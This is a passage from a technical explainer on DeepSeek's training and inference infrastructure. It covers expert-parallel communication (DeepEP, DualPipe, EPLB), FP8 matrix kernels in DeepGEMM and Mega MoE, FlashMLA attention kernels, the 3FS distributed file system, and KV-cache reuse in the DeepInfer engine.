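| 8 Blackwell GPUs, NVLink only, fastest setting | 64 | 0.65 ms at 726 GB/s | 1.27 ms at 740 GB/s |
| 8 Blackwell GPUs, NVLink only, fewest SMs | 24 | 0.73 ms at 643 GB/s | 1.39 ms at 675 GB/s |

The 90 GB/s in the first row exceeds the network card's limit of about 50 GB/s. DeepSeek says its figures are "logical bandwidth" and include traffic that stays on the sender's side. With two machines, about half of the copies stay local, so the card carries about 45 GB/s. With four machines, about three quarters of the copies leave, so the card carries about 46 of the 61 GB/s. These results are nearly the same, which suggests that DeepSeek counts one copy of a token per machine, including the sender's own.

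On that reading, the times for the multi-machine systems are too long, because DeepEP removes duplicates. A token in the two-machine system needs at most two copies, however many experts process it. Dispatch then moves 0.12 logical GB in about 1.3 milliseconds, and combine moves 0.23 GB in about 2.9 milliseconds on Hopper. V3 has 58 MoE layers, so dispatch and combine would take about a quarter of a second per forward pass if the GPUs did nothing else during the transfers.

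### What version 2 gained

DeepSeek reports that version 2 reaches up to 1.3 times version 1's peak performance. In the published tables, dispatch bandwidth rose from 43 to 90 GB/s across 16 GPUs, but only from 58 to 61 GB/s across 32. These results are hard to compare directly because DeepSeek ran the earlier tests on H800s with half as many tokens and identifies the later GPUs only as Hopper. The H800 has slower NVLink than the H100, which may account for some of the difference at 16 GPUs.

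The saving in SMs probably matters more. DeepSeek says that for training like V3's, version 2 needs four to six SMs, down from 24 in version 1, and is at least as fast. On a chip with 132 SMs, that leaves 126 to 128 for arithmetic instead of 108, an increase of 17–19%.

A training run would gain less than that, because the extra SMs help only while communication and arithmetic overlap, and they do little for kernels that spend their time waiting for memory. Starting from 24 SMs also slightly overstates the gain. DeepSeek's V3 training used up to 20, as Zhao and colleagues confirm, and from that baseline the increase is 12.5–14%. In the two-machine test, version 2 used 12 SMs, which left 11% more for arithmetic than version 1 did.

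Version 2 is also easier to set up. It calculates how many SMs to use, whereas version 1's default settings suited DeepSeek's cluster, so DeepSeek advised users to run tests on their own. A single interface now handles both large and small batches, and DeepEP can spread experts over up to 2,048 GPUs. DeepSeek has published results for only up to 32 GPUs, though it expects the same efficiency on larger systems based on its internal experience.

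Communication within a single NVLink system can still be made faster. Li and colleagues tested DeepEP V2.5 against their own library on eight Nvidia B300 GPUs. With one token per GPU, a round trip took 47.9 microseconds with DeepEP and 17.4 with theirs. From 256 tokens upwards, their library was only 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as DeepEP.

One reason is that DeepEP, when used with DeepGEMM, copies each arriving token once for every local expert that needs it. The Nvidia library leaves tokens where they arrive and gives the matrix kernel a list of their positions. The engineers were testing their own product, but they ran DeepEP with the settings from DeepEP's tests. Their library can't send tokens over RDMA, so it can't replace DeepEP across a larger cluster.

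### DualPipe: hiding the transfers

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 would take about as much time for communication as for computation. DualPipe overlaps much of the communication with computation by pairing two batches on the same GPU, one on its forward pass and the other on its backward pass.

A simplified example has eight steps of one millisecond each. Batch A is moving forward through a layer, and batch B is moving backward through another:

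| Millisecond | SMs compute | Network carries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's attention | B's gradients to the experts |
| 2 | B's expert corrections | A's tokens to the experts |
| 3 | A's experts | B's gradients back |
| 4 | B's attention corrections | A's results back |

Each batch still goes through its steps in the right order, but the GPU finishes all eight in four milliseconds. In practice the backward pass takes longer than the forward pass, so DeepSeek divides it into smaller pieces and adjusts how many SMs work on communication. If communication takes longer than the computation running alongside it, the GPU has to wait for the rest.

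This pairing is why DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends of the model. With eight GPUs in a row, the first and last GPUs each hold both the first and last eighths of the layers. Every part of the model is therefore stored twice, which uses more memory. DeepSeek considered this acceptable because V3's experts, which make up most of the model, were already spread thinly over 64 GPUs.

The schedule also reduces the time that GPUs wait for work at the start and end of a training step. For a row of P GPUs, the idle time under the common schedule and under DualPipe is:

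common schedule: (P − 1) × (F + B)

DualPipe: (P/2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W)

F is the time for a forward pass through one GPU's layers, B is the time for a backward pass, W is the part of B that computes weight corrections, and FB is the time for an overlapped pair. With P = 8, F = 1, B = 2, W = 1 and FB = 3, idle time falls from 21 units to 6. An earlier schedule, ZB1P, also splits the backward pass and would already cut idle time to 7. DualPipe's main advantage over ZB1P is therefore the hidden communication, which these formulas don't fully show.

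Zhao and colleagues report that a step in DeepSeek's real training run, on 2,048 H800 GPUs, took 19.9 seconds and still included about 2.1 seconds of waiting.

Inference has no backward pass, so DeepSeek overlaps two batches of user requests instead. While the GPUs compute attention or run the experts for one batch, the other batch's data moves between GPUs. Mega MoE takes this further by overlapping transfers and arithmetic inside a single kernel.

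### EPLB: copying the busy experts

Overlap doesn't help much when one GPU has far more work than the others, because the layer isn't complete until the slowest GPU finishes. Li and colleagues measured the effect with artificially skewed routing on eight B300 GPUs with 1,024 tokens each. When the busiest GPU had up to 1.9 times its fair share of expert work, the layer took 50–70% longer with all three software designs they tested.

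EPLB evens out the load by making extra copies of popular experts. Suppose four GPUs hold one expert each, and the experts receive 600, 200, 100 and 100 tokens. The first GPU has 600 tokens to process, although an even share would be 250. If each GPU has room for one more expert, the balancer can place four copies of expert A and two of expert B:

| GPU | Experts before | Tokens before | Experts after | Tokens after |
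|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 600 | A, B | 150 + 100 = 250 |
| 1 | B | 200 | A, B | 150 + 100 = 250 |
| 2 | C | 100 | A, C | 150 + 100 = 250 |
| 3 | D | 100 | A, D | 150 + 100 = 250 |

The copies have identical weights, so the model's answers don't depend on which copy processes a token. The router still selects expert A, and the software looks up where a copy is. Operators can therefore move experts without changing the communication kernels.

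In this example the GPUs need twice as much memory for experts, but real deployments need much less extra memory. For prefill with V3, DeepSeek used groups of 32 GPUs, each with eight ordinary experts and one duplicate. It chose the duplicates from recent traffic and updated them about every ten minutes. Because a plan based on past traffic can't adjust to a sudden change in what users ask, DeepSeek was also exploring a method that would keep more duplicates on each GPU and choose which to use before every layer.

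V3's training relied mainly on a different remedy, in which the software made overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen after each step and underused ones slightly more likely. This works while the model is still learning, but changing the router's choices in a finished model would change its answers, so copying experts suits inference better. In July 2026, Moonshot released MoonEP, a communication library that aims to remove load imbalance in both training and inference, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library* (2026).

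## How do FP8 matrix kernels work?

After dispatch delivers the tokens, each expert multiplies them by its weight matrices. DeepGEMM does this with eight-bit numbers. Its speed depends largely on how the GPU moves data, and its accuracy on how the software scales the numbers before converting them to eight bits.

### Multiplying in tiles

Suppose matrix A has one row for each of M tokens, with K values in each row. Multiplying it by a K × N weight matrix B gives an M × N matrix C. Each entry of C is a sum of K products, so computing C takes 2MNK operations.

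The GPU divides C into rectangular tiles and assigns them to its SMs. To compute a tile, an SM copies a narrow strip of A and a narrow strip of B into its own fast memory. Its tensor cores, which are circuits for matrix multiplication, multiply the strips and add the products to a running total for each entry of the tile. The SM repeats this along the K dimension, fetching the next pair of strips while the tensor cores work on the current pair, and then writes the finished tile to main memory.

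Tiling saves transfers because the SM uses each number many times after fetching it. For a tile with m rows and n columns, each step along K brings in m + n numbers and uses them in 2mn operations. With one-byte numbers:

operations per byte = 2mn ÷ (m + n)

A 128 × 128 tile therefore gets 128 operations from each byte, and a 256 × 256 tile gets 256. Many of the fetches come from a cache that all the SMs share. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cache supplies about 22 terabytes a second on Nvidia's GB300 systems, while main memory supplies 8.

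Large tiles need more space for running totals, and a small matrix may not divide into enough tiles to occupy every SM. In an example from the *DeepGEMM* documentation, tiles of 128 × 128 would divide a 256 × 7,168 output into 112 pieces, leaving 20 of an H800's 132 SMs idle. DeepGEMM can also use tiles 112 columns wide, which makes 128 pieces and leaves only four SMs idle.

Moving data uses energy even when it fully overlaps with arithmetic. A GPU that reaches its power limit lowers its clock speed, so a kernel's running time is then roughly the energy it uses divided by the power limit. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured this on a B200 with a 1,000-watt limit. When PyTorch's default kernel multiplied two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, data movement took 17.9% of the energy. The researchers' own kernel used tiles of up to 256 × 480 to move less data. It needed 0.6% more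 clock cycles than the best kernel in Nvidia's cuBLAS library but ran 5.19% faster.

### Why eight-bit numbers lose small values

FP8 roughly doubles the peak speed of the tensor cores. On an H100 it reaches about 1,990 trillion operations a second, according to *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025). Software determines how much of that gain a user gets. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports that AMD's matrix library keeps most of FP8's twofold advantage on the MI300A, except in small multiplications. In the one shortfall the researchers traced, the library had selected a poor kernel.

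Eight bits can represent at most 256 different values. The E4M3 format uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent, which sets a number's size, and three for the mantissa, which holds its digits. Its largest value is 448 and its smallest positive value is about 0.002. The format has only eight evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so rounding can change a number by up to about 6%.

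Software uses this full range by multiplying the numbers by a scale before converting them, so that the largest becomes 448. If one number is much larger than the rest, small values can round to zero. Suppose a matrix contains an outlier of 448 and a value of 0.0005. The scale is then 1, and 0.0005 rounds to zero because it is less than half the smallest positive value the format can represent.

If the small value belongs to a separate group whose largest member is 0.01, the scale for that group is 448 ÷ 0.01 = 44,800, which turns 0.0005 into 22.4. Between 16 and 32, E4M3 contains only even numbers, so 22.4 rounds to 22. Dividing by 44,800 gives back 0.000491, an error of about 2%.

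### Fine-grained scaling

Earlier FP8 training software usually gave a whole matrix one scale. Nvidia's Transformer Engine library can estimate it from the past, a method called delayed scaling:

scale = largest FP8 value ÷ (2ᵐ × largest absolute value in the last ℓ steps)

*Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) uses this method with a safety margin m of 0 and a history ℓ of 1,024. A single outlier can therefore reduce the precision of every other number in the matrix for the next thousand steps.

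DeepSeek-V3 uses a separate scale for every 128 consecutive values in a token's vector and for every 128 × 128 block of weights. A token's 7,168 values therefore get 56 scales. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the software computes these scales from the current values, not from values in earlier steps. DeepSeek also tried 128 × 128 blocks for activations, the values that pass between layers, but training became unstable.

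Let a and b be the stored FP8 numbers, and let sA and sB be the factors that restore their original size. The scaled product is:

C(i, j) = Σ over g of [ sA(i, g) × sB(g, h) × Σ over k in g of a(i, k) × b(k, j) ]

Here g is a group of 128 positions along K, and h is the block of 128 columns that contains column j. The inner sum uses only FP8 numbers, and the kernel applies the scales once for every 128 products. Each scale takes four bytes, so the scales add about 3% to the size of the activations and almost nothing to the size of the weights.

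Small groups also let DeepSeek use E4M3 throughout training. Earlier frameworks switched in the backward pass to E5M2, which has a wider range but only two mantissa bits. But the backward pass needs the activations grouped down the matrix instead of across it, so the software has to read the stored numbers, undo their scaling, transpose the matrix and convert it to FP8 again.

DeepSeek tested FP8 training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters and found that the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16. Each run covered about 1 trillion tokens, while V3 is a much larger model and was trained on 14.8 trillion. DeepSeek also kept the embedding layer, output head, router, normalisation and attention in 16 or 32 bits, so the result is evidence for mixing formats more than for using FP8 alone. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) notes that earlier FP8 training schemes used no more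 than one scale per row. It argues that new schemes need careful testing to show that they match BF16 beyond familiar models and settings.

### Two-level accumulation

Precision can also be lost when the GPU adds up the products. DeepSeek found that the tensor cores in its Hopper GPUs keep only about 14 bits of precision when summing FP8 products, whereas FP32 keeps 24. In a simplified example, a 14-bit total of 10,000 cannot store fractions, so adding 0.4 a thousand times leaves it unchanged instead of raising it by 400. When DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices with an inner dimension K of 4,096, it found errors of up to nearly 2%.

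DeepGEMM limits the loss of precision by adding in two stages. The tensor cores add 128 products, then the kernel copies the partial sum to the SM's general-purpose arithmetic units (CUDA cores), which multiply it by the two scales and add the result to an FP32 total. A sum over 7,168 products takes 56 rounds. Each round covers one group of values that share a scale, so the kernel can apply the scales and add in FP32 in the same step.

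The extra work need not leave the tensor cores idle, because two groups of threads share an SM and one can keep multiplying while the other updates its FP32 totals. DeepSeek chose an interval of 128 as the shortest that improved precision substantially without slowing the kernel much. The result is still less precise than adding everything in FP32, and Zhao and colleagues asked chip makers to build tensor cores that can apply the scales directly.

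Blackwell chips have hardware support for MXFP8, a format with a scale for each small group of numbers. According to PyTorch, the peak speed of MXFP8 is up to twice that of BF16. *DeepGEMM* uses ordinary 32-bit numbers as scales on Hopper and eight-bit powers of two on Blackwell. Because Hopper lacks hardware support for MXFP8, its kernels contain a lot of code that Blackwell kernels don't need.

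### Compiling for one shape at a time

DeepGEMM compiles each kernel when a program first uses it, which is called just-in-time compilation, and saves it for reuse. Most kernel libraries instead come with many kernels already compiled for different matrix sizes. Just-in-time compilation lets DeepGEMM treat the exact matrix dimensions as constants, so the compiler can write out loops in full and avoid using registers, the SM's fastest storage, for numbers that never change. This helps most with small matrices, where such overhead takes up more of the running time.

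DeepGEMM picks the tile size and other settings by fixed rules and doesn't time the alternatives. The first use of each shape is slower because the program has to wait for the compiler. An option added in May 2025 made compilation up to ten times faster, but the resulting kernel was sometimes slower.

The first version of DeepGEMM edited the compiler's output. DeepSeek had noticed that a newer Nvidia compiler produced faster FP8 code and traced the difference to one bit in a series of addition instructions. Its engineers wrote a script to make similar changes in DeepGEMM's compiled code, which improved speed by more than 10% in some cases, though they said their explanation of why it worked was a guess. They removed the script in July 2025 because Nvidia's compiler had begun to make the change automatically.

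DeepSeek uses DeepGEMM for consistent outputs as well as speed. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, so a token's output can change slightly with the other requests in its batch. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with DeepGEMM throughout the model to prevent this. In most cases it also had to give up split-K, which speeds up small batches by dividing one long sum among several SMs. DeepSeek says other optimisations recovered the lost speed in most important cases. Identical outputs make it easier to find bugs and to keep training consistent with inference.

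### Experts with unequal numbers of tokens

DeepGEMM's grouped kernels require all the experts' weight matrices to have the same shape but let the number of tokens vary. For training and prefill, the software places all the experts' tokens one after another in a single matrix. Each expert's section has to fill a whole number of tiles, so the software adds empty rows. With tiles 128 rows high, the padding could look like this:

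| Expert | Tokens | Rows after padding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 384 |
| B | 40 | 128 |
| C | 128 | 128 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 468 | 640 |

About 27% of the rows are empty, but the share is much smaller when each expert has thousands of tokens. *TMA-Adaptive FP8 Grouped GEMM* (2025) presents a modified Hopper kernel that accepts groups without padding.

For decoding, DeepGEMM can take as input the fixed-size regions that DeepEP's low-latency path fills. The kernel reads the token counts on the GPU and skips the unused part of each region, so it works with CUDA graphs.

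Even a good grouped kernel underuses the tensor cores when groups are very small. NVIDIA's *MoE as Dense GEMM* describes an alternative that runs the experts as one large multiplication and discards the results for token-expert pairs the router didn't select. This does unnecessary arithmetic, but most of the time in decoding goes to loading weights anyway. On B200 GPUs, the method was up to 1.12 times as fast as NVIDIA's grouped kernel and worked best with 64 to 208 tokens.

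### How fast DeepGEMM is

DeepSeek published speeds for the first version of DeepGEMM on H800 GPUs with version 12.8 of Nvidia's compiler. It compared them with the speeds of its own carefully optimised internal code, built on Nvidia's CUTLASS 3.6 library. The table gives some of the results in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations a second. The share of peak is relative to the H100's 1,990 TFLOPS, since the H800 has the same FP8 arithmetic speed.

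| Tokens × N × K | Speed (TFLOPS) | Share of peak | Speed relative to DeepSeek's CUTLASS code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 2,112 × 7,168 | 206 | 10% | 2.7× |
| 64 × 7,168 × 16,384 | 336 | 17% | 1.4× |
| 128 × 7,168 × 16,384 | 645 | 32% | 1.4× |
| 4,096 × 7,168 × 16,384 | 1,358 | 68% | 1.2× |
| 4,096 × 32,768 × 512 | 590 | 30% | 1.0× |
| 4 experts with 8,192 tokens each, × 4,096 × 7,168 | 1,297 | 65% | 1.2× |
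| 4 experts with 256 tokens each, × 4,096 × 7,168 | 932 | 47% | 1.1× |

The shares are low for small batches because memory speed limits the kernel. In the second row, DeepGEMM reads and writes 2,668 gigabytes a second, about 80% of what the memory can deliver, so no kernel could run the same job much faster. The 512-value sums in the fifth row are so short that the GPU spends much of its time writing out results. Most of DeepGEMM's advantage over the CUTLASS code comes with small batches.

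By 18 April 2025, DeepSeek had raised DeepGEMM's top speed on the H800 to 1,550 TFLOPS, or 78% of peak. DeepGEMM was also fast on Hopper in outside measurements, but its absolute speeds were lower. *MOSS* (2025) compares FP8 kernels on an H800 across seven matrix shapes. DeepGEMM averaged 0.54 milliseconds, against 0.77 for the MOSS kernel, 0.84 for Transformer Engine and 3.73 for a research system called COAT. On the largest shape, with all three dimensions equal to 8,192, DeepGEMM took 1.23 milliseconds, which works out to about 890 TFLOPS. A different version of the library or a lower clock speed might explain why this is far below DeepSeek's figure.

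Liu and colleagues ran a broader test, using 60 shapes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models and runs long enough for the clock speed to settle. On average, their kernel was 5.12% faster than DeepGEMM on the H100 NVL, an H100 version limited to 400 watts, and 8.64% faster on the B200. They have an interest in their own kernel's results, but their figures can also be used to compare DeepGEMM with cuBLAS 13.1. On the H100 NVL, DeepGEMM was about 1.4% faster than the best cuBLAS kernel for each shape and 12% faster than PyTorch's default choice. On the B200, it was about 3% slower than the best cuBLAS kernel and 2% slower than the default. DeepGEMM probably helped Hopper users most in 2025, before cuBLAS handled fine-grained scaling well.

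The same test shows that short benchmarks can overstate a kernel's sustained speed, because a B200 may exceed its power limit for the first few hundred milliseconds under full load. Kernels run 13–21% faster during that period than they do later.

### Mega MoE: one kernel for the whole expert layer

An expert usually consists of two matrix multiplications with an activation function, a simple non-linear step, between them. Dispatch and combine bring the total to five stages, which a conventional engine runs as separate kernels. Mega MoE, which DeepSeek added to DeepGEMM in April 2026, runs all five in a single kernel. It keeps the tokens in FP8 and the experts' weights in FP4.

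The kernel divides the experts on each GPU into waves. While the tensor cores process one wave, the GPU fetches tokens for the next and sends back results from the last. Suppose that dispatch for all the experts takes 3 units of time, computation 12 and combine 6. One after another, they take 21. With three equal waves, only the first wave's dispatch and the last wave's combine have no computation alongside them:

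time = 12 + (3 + 6) ÷ 3 = 15

Six waves would reduce the time to 13.5. But very small waves give the tensor cores too little work at once and add coordination delays. Sul and colleagues tuned a similar kernel for training and found that the best batch size for each round of overlap ranged from 512 to 32,768 tokens, depending on the model and the load.

Overlap can hide all the communication only if the network is fast enough. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an expert contains three matrices of size h × d, where h is the length of a token's vector and d is the expert's inner width of 3,072. Each token sent to an expert needs 6hd operations. It also needs 3h bytes of communication, since each value again takes one byte out and two back. The limit is therefore:

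peak operations per second ÷ network bytes per second ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144

A B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion FP8 operations a second at peak and transfer 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink. That is a ratio of 5,000 operations per byte, which is within the limit. Over an RDMA link of 100 gigabytes a second, the ratio would be 45,000, which helps explain why DeepSeek built the kernel for GPUs connected by NVLink.

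In Mega MoE, the receiver reads tokens from the sender's memory, whereas in DeepEP the sender writes them into the receiver's memory. Reading helps a kernel that exchanges many small pieces, because the receiver doesn't have to wait for a notice from every other GPU. On GB300 systems, Sul and colleagues found that such notices added 39–135 microseconds to a dispatch when senders wrote the data, and at most 4 microseconds when receivers read it.

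DeepSeek reports that its fused design made general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions with separate kernels, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses matter most, such as serving AI agents at high speed. DeepSeek tested the design on Nvidia and Ascend chips, but the April release contained only the Nvidia version. Liu and colleagues later made the kernel 2.6–5.2% faster on eight B200s, mostly by reducing its energy use. DeepSeek had already identified power as a limit, because a fused kernel keeps the arithmetic units, memory and network busy at the same time.

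Fusing communication with computation doesn't always help. *MonoMoE* (2026) finds that for small batches on a single machine, it is better to fuse the experts' computation but keep communication separate. A kernel that also handled communication would occupy every SM while it waited for tokens, and there would be little computation to overlap with the transfers. DeepSeek's gains with small batches don't necessarily contradict this, since more GPUs or slower links leave more waiting time to overlap with computation.

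The published kernel can't be used for training because it has no backward pass. Sul and colleagues' open-source kernel supports training on GB300 systems, and its forward pass is up to 2.37 times as fast as that of the best public alternative they tested. AMD's *MegaMoE* also supports training, with two fused kernels instead of one. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), AI agents wrote a related fused FP8 kernel for DeepSeek-V3's experts.

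DeepSeek has since extended fusion to other parts of the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists two more fused kernels in DeepGEMM, Mega-Gate and Mega-mHC. Most of the model's layers now need only 15 kernels in prefill and 11 in decoding. Mega MoE also works outside DeepSeek's own engine. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* includes a vLLM setup that runs V4.1-Flash with it.

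### FlashMLA: the attention kernels

FlashMLA handles attention, which DeepSeek-V3 computes with multi-head latent attention (MLA). MLA compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector before storing it in the KV cache. The library has dense kernels, which read every earlier token, and sparse kernels, which read only those the model has selected.

The sparse decoding kernel applies fine-grained scaling to the cache. For each token it stores 512 FP8 values, four scales that cover 128 values each, and 64 values that encode the token's position, kept in BF16 because they need more precision. This takes 656 bytes, 43% less than storing everything in BF16. The kernel converts the FP8 values back to BF16 before multiplying, so it saves memory and bandwidth but doesn't use the faster FP8 arithmetic.

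The documentation for DeepSeek's *FlashMLA* gives these top speeds:

| Kernel | H800, CUDA 12.8 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense decoding | 660 TFLOPS, or 3,000 GB/s when memory is the limit | Not supported |
| Sparse decoding | 410 TFLOPS | 350 TFLOPS |
| Sparse prefill | 640 TFLOPS | 1,450 TFLOPS, CUDA 12.9 |
| Dense prefill | Not supported | 1,460 TFLOPS, measured by Nvidia |

On the H800, dense decoding reaches about two thirds of the chip's BF16 peak and 90% of its memory bandwidth. Sparse decoding is slower, probably in part because it has to convert data from FP8. Sparse decoding also ran more slowly on the B200 than on the older H800, and DeepSeek said it had not yet really optimised the B200 version.

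## How do the published file system and inference engine work?

A fast kernel helps little while the GPU is waiting for data or for its next batch of work. DeepSeek's file system, 3FS, addresses the wait for data, and its inference engine, DeepInfer, addresses the wait for work. The KV cache connects the two, because a service can store it on disk and reuse it for a later request.

### Three kinds of disk traffic

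Engineers designed most distributed file systems for other work. According to *3FS*, an engineer's article on the design, Ceph and Lustre aim to support programs of any kind, while HDFS suits analytics jobs that scan large files. AI clusters have three unusual patterns:

- **Training samples.** Thousands of machines read small pieces from random places in petabytes of data. Ordinary file systems speed up reading by keeping recent data in memory and fetching the next part of a file early. Neither helps much here, because the next sample is somewhere else, and newer data will have replaced the current one in memory by the time the run needs it again.
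- **Checkpoints.** Many machines write terabytes at the same moment, then almost nothing for several minutes.
- **KV caches.** The inference engine looks up stored results by key, as in a database, while a user waits for the answer.

3FS is older than DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek brings disruption to AI-optimized parallel file systems* dates its use to at least 2019, when the clusters belonged to High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded DeepSeek. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes the version that served a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. This version ran on 180 storage machines, each with 16 solid-state drives (SSDs) and two 200-gigabit network cards. The 2,880 drives held about 22 petabytes, with two copies of everything. Together the network cards could send 9 terabytes a second, and DeepSeek measured an actual rate of 8 terabytes a second.

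### One read and one write

3FS has four parts. A client runs on every machine that uses the files, and a storage service runs on every machine that holds them. The metadata service records each file's name and location, and the cluster manager tracks which machines are working.

Suppose a training job opens the file /a/b/foo.txt. The metadata service keeps its records in FoundationDB, an open-source database of keys and values, where each key combines a folder's number with a name. Yang and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-AI Fire-Flyer File System (3FS)*, trace the lookup:

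folder 0 + "a" → folder 1

folder 1 + "b" → folder 2

folder 2 + "foo.txt" → the file's number

A second table gives the file's size and location. 3FS divides files into chunks and stores copies of each chunk on a chain of drives in different machines. The location consists of a starting point in a numbered list of chains and the number of chains to use. If a file starts at chain 40 and uses four chains, its first four chunks go to chains 40 to 43 and the fifth goes back to chain 40. The client can therefore work out where every chunk is without contacting the metadata service again.

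To read a chunk, the client sends a request to any machine in the chain. The storage service there loads the chunk from its SSD and requests permission from the client to send it. Once the client grants permission, the service writes the data directly into the client's memory by RDMA and sends a short message confirming that the data have arrived.

In DeepSeek's file system, storage machines ask a client for permission before sending it data, and the client lets only a limited number send at a time. This makes each read slower, but without it, dozens of machines could answer one client at once and block its network link. DeepSeek had to solve this in software because it had switched off the network cards' own congestion control after finding no settings that worked for both file traffic and training traffic.

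A write must pass through every machine in the chain. The client sends the new data to the first machine, which marks the new version as "dirty", meaning not yet safe to read, and passes it to the next. When the last machine has stored the data, it commits the new version and sends a confirmation back up the chain, which lets each machine mark its copy as clean. This method is called chain replication with apportioned queries (CRAQ).

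Any machine with a clean copy can answer a read immediately. In standard CRAQ, a machine with a dirty copy first asks the last machine which version is current. *An Intro to DeepSeek's Distributed File System* explains that this can overload the last machine when programs keep reading data that others are changing. 3FS instead has the client retry shortly afterwards, and training samples rarely change anyway.

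Chaining machines together slows writes in 3FS, because their delays add up and the slowest one limits throughput. Yang and Li warn that 3FS may write much more slowly than other designs. The trade-off makes sense for training, which reads far more than it writes.

The placement of chains also matters when a machine fails. Suppose a cluster has five machines and keeps three copies of every chunk. If all the chains used the same three machines, losing one would remove a third of the reading capacity. Spreading the chains over all five reduces the loss to a fifth.

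### How fast 3FS is

DeepSeek's documentation, *Fire-Flyer File System*, gives three tests:

| Test | Machines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading under heavy load | 180 storage machines and more than 500 clients | 6.6 TiB/s in total |
| Sorting 110.5 TiB of data with smallpond | 25 storage machines and 50 compute machines | 30 minutes 14 seconds, or 3.66 TiB a minute |
| Reading KV caches | Clients with one 400-gigabit network card each | Up to 40 GiB/s per client |

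The first result is about 40 gigabytes a second per storage machine, which is four fifths of what its network cards can carry. Training jobs were also reading in the background, at 1.4 terabytes a second according to Tom's Hardware.

The second test used smallpond, DeepSeek's data-processing tool. It first divided the records into 8,192 groups with similar keys, then sorted each group separately. Both stages read from and wrote to 3FS, so this was the only one of the three tests that involved much writing.

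*Network Storage and Scaling Characteristics of a Distributed Filesystem* reports a student's independent test of 3FS. The student's newer cluster had five machines, each with a 100-gigabit network link and one fast SSD for the test, and 3FS kept three copies of the data. Reads reached 10.3 gigabytes a second and writes 1.8, about 90% and 86% of what the student had predicted from the hardware alone. Individual operations were further from the predictions. Reading one megabyte took 1.09 milliseconds instead of the predicted 0.48, and writing it took 2.55 instead of 1.38.

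3FS can therefore use most of the available bandwidth on a small cluster too. Neither DeepSeek's tests nor the student's compare it with other file systems on the same machines, so they don't show whether a lab would gain by switching to 3FS.

The slow write path is less of a problem for checkpoints than it might seem, because the GPUs don't have to wait for the disks. Each machine copies its part of the model's state from the GPUs to main memory, then writes it to 3FS in the background at more than 10 GiB a second. At that speed, 64 machines could save the six terabytes of Wojdyla's 535-billion-parameter model in about nine seconds. DeepSeek usually saved every five minutes, so it lost only the last five minutes of training when hardware failed.

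### From files to KV caches

The stored keys and values for a piece of text depend only on that text and the text before it, so the engine can reuse them whenever two requests begin with the same tokens. 3FS-KV, a layer DeepSeek built on top of 3FS, lets programs store and fetch data by key. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* reports that caching on disk cut the cost of serving models by an order of magnitude. Savings that large depend on users sending a lot of repeated text.

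DeepSeek's newer models have a much smaller cache. V4.1-Flash, the model that DeepInfer runs, stores 890 bytes per token in the part of its cache that covers the whole text, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. At that rate, a prompt of 98,000 tokens, the average in DeepSeek's December figures, takes up 87 megabytes. A machine reading at 40 GiB/s could load it in about two milliseconds. Processing the prompt from scratch would take at least a third of a second on a B200 at its peak FP8 speed, because it requires about 1.6 quadrillion operations even without counting attention. DeepSeek keeps this part of the cache on SSDs for at least 72 hours.

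The model also has a short-range cache. Every layer attends separately to the most recent 128 tokens and stores its own less compressed data for them. In V4, this data filled nearly half of the SSD cache, although a conversation usually needs it for only a few minutes. For V4.1, DeepSeek moved it to a shared pool that uses 10% of each machine's main memory and deletes entries after minutes.

When a user returns an hour later, the long-range cache is still on disk but the short-range cache is gone. Rebuilding it exactly would take a lot of computation, because each layer's data depend on the previous 128 tokens in the layer below, so the engine would have to go back another 128 tokens for every layer. DeepSeek instead reruns only the last 128 tokens of the stored text and accepts an approximate result.

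### Rerunning the last 128 tokens

DeepSeek uses a similar shortcut to avoid nearly half the work of prefill. It divides V4.1-Flash's 40 layers into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder. In an ordinary model, every prompt token goes through all the layers, because each layer computes its own part of the KV cache. In V4.1-Flash, the decoder's long-range cache comes directly from the encoder's final output, so most prompt tokens can skip the decoder.

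The decoder still needs its short-range cache before it can write the first token of the answer. Computing this exactly would mean running the last 20 × 128 = 2,560 prompt tokens through the decoder. DeepInfer runs only the last 128. For a new prompt of 98,000 tokens, we can count how many times a token passes through a layer:

ordinary model: 98,000 × 40 = 3,920,000

V4.1-Flash: 98,000 × 20 + 128 × 20 = 1,962,560

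With a prompt this long, even the exact method would add little computation. This overhead matters much more in a long conversation where the user adds 200 tokens and the rest is already in the cache. An ordinary model would need 8,000 layer passes for the new tokens. Exact reconstruction would need more than 51,000 in the decoder alone, while the shortcut would need 6,560 for both halves combined. AI agents often work this way, reading a short tool result after each step.

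DeepSeek found that the approximation had a negligible effect on answer quality, and it simulated the decoder shortcut during the later stages of training so that the model could adapt. With the encoder shortcut, however, the values computed for new text depend slightly on where the cached text ended, so the same prompt can lead to slightly different calculations depending on what was in the cache. The evidence on quality is DeepSeek's own, but outsiders can check it because the model and the engine are public.

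### Preparing the next batch early

During decoding, an engine repeats the same cycle for every token. The CPU chooses the requests for the next batch and finds their cached data. The GPU runs the model and selects the new tokens, then the CPU records them and checks which answers are complete. In a simple engine, the GPU is idle while the CPU works. Faster kernels make this idle time a larger share of the cycle.

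In DeepInfer, the CPU prepares the next batch while the GPU works on the current one. If the GPU takes 10 milliseconds and the CPU takes 2, this reduces the cycle from 12 milliseconds to 10.

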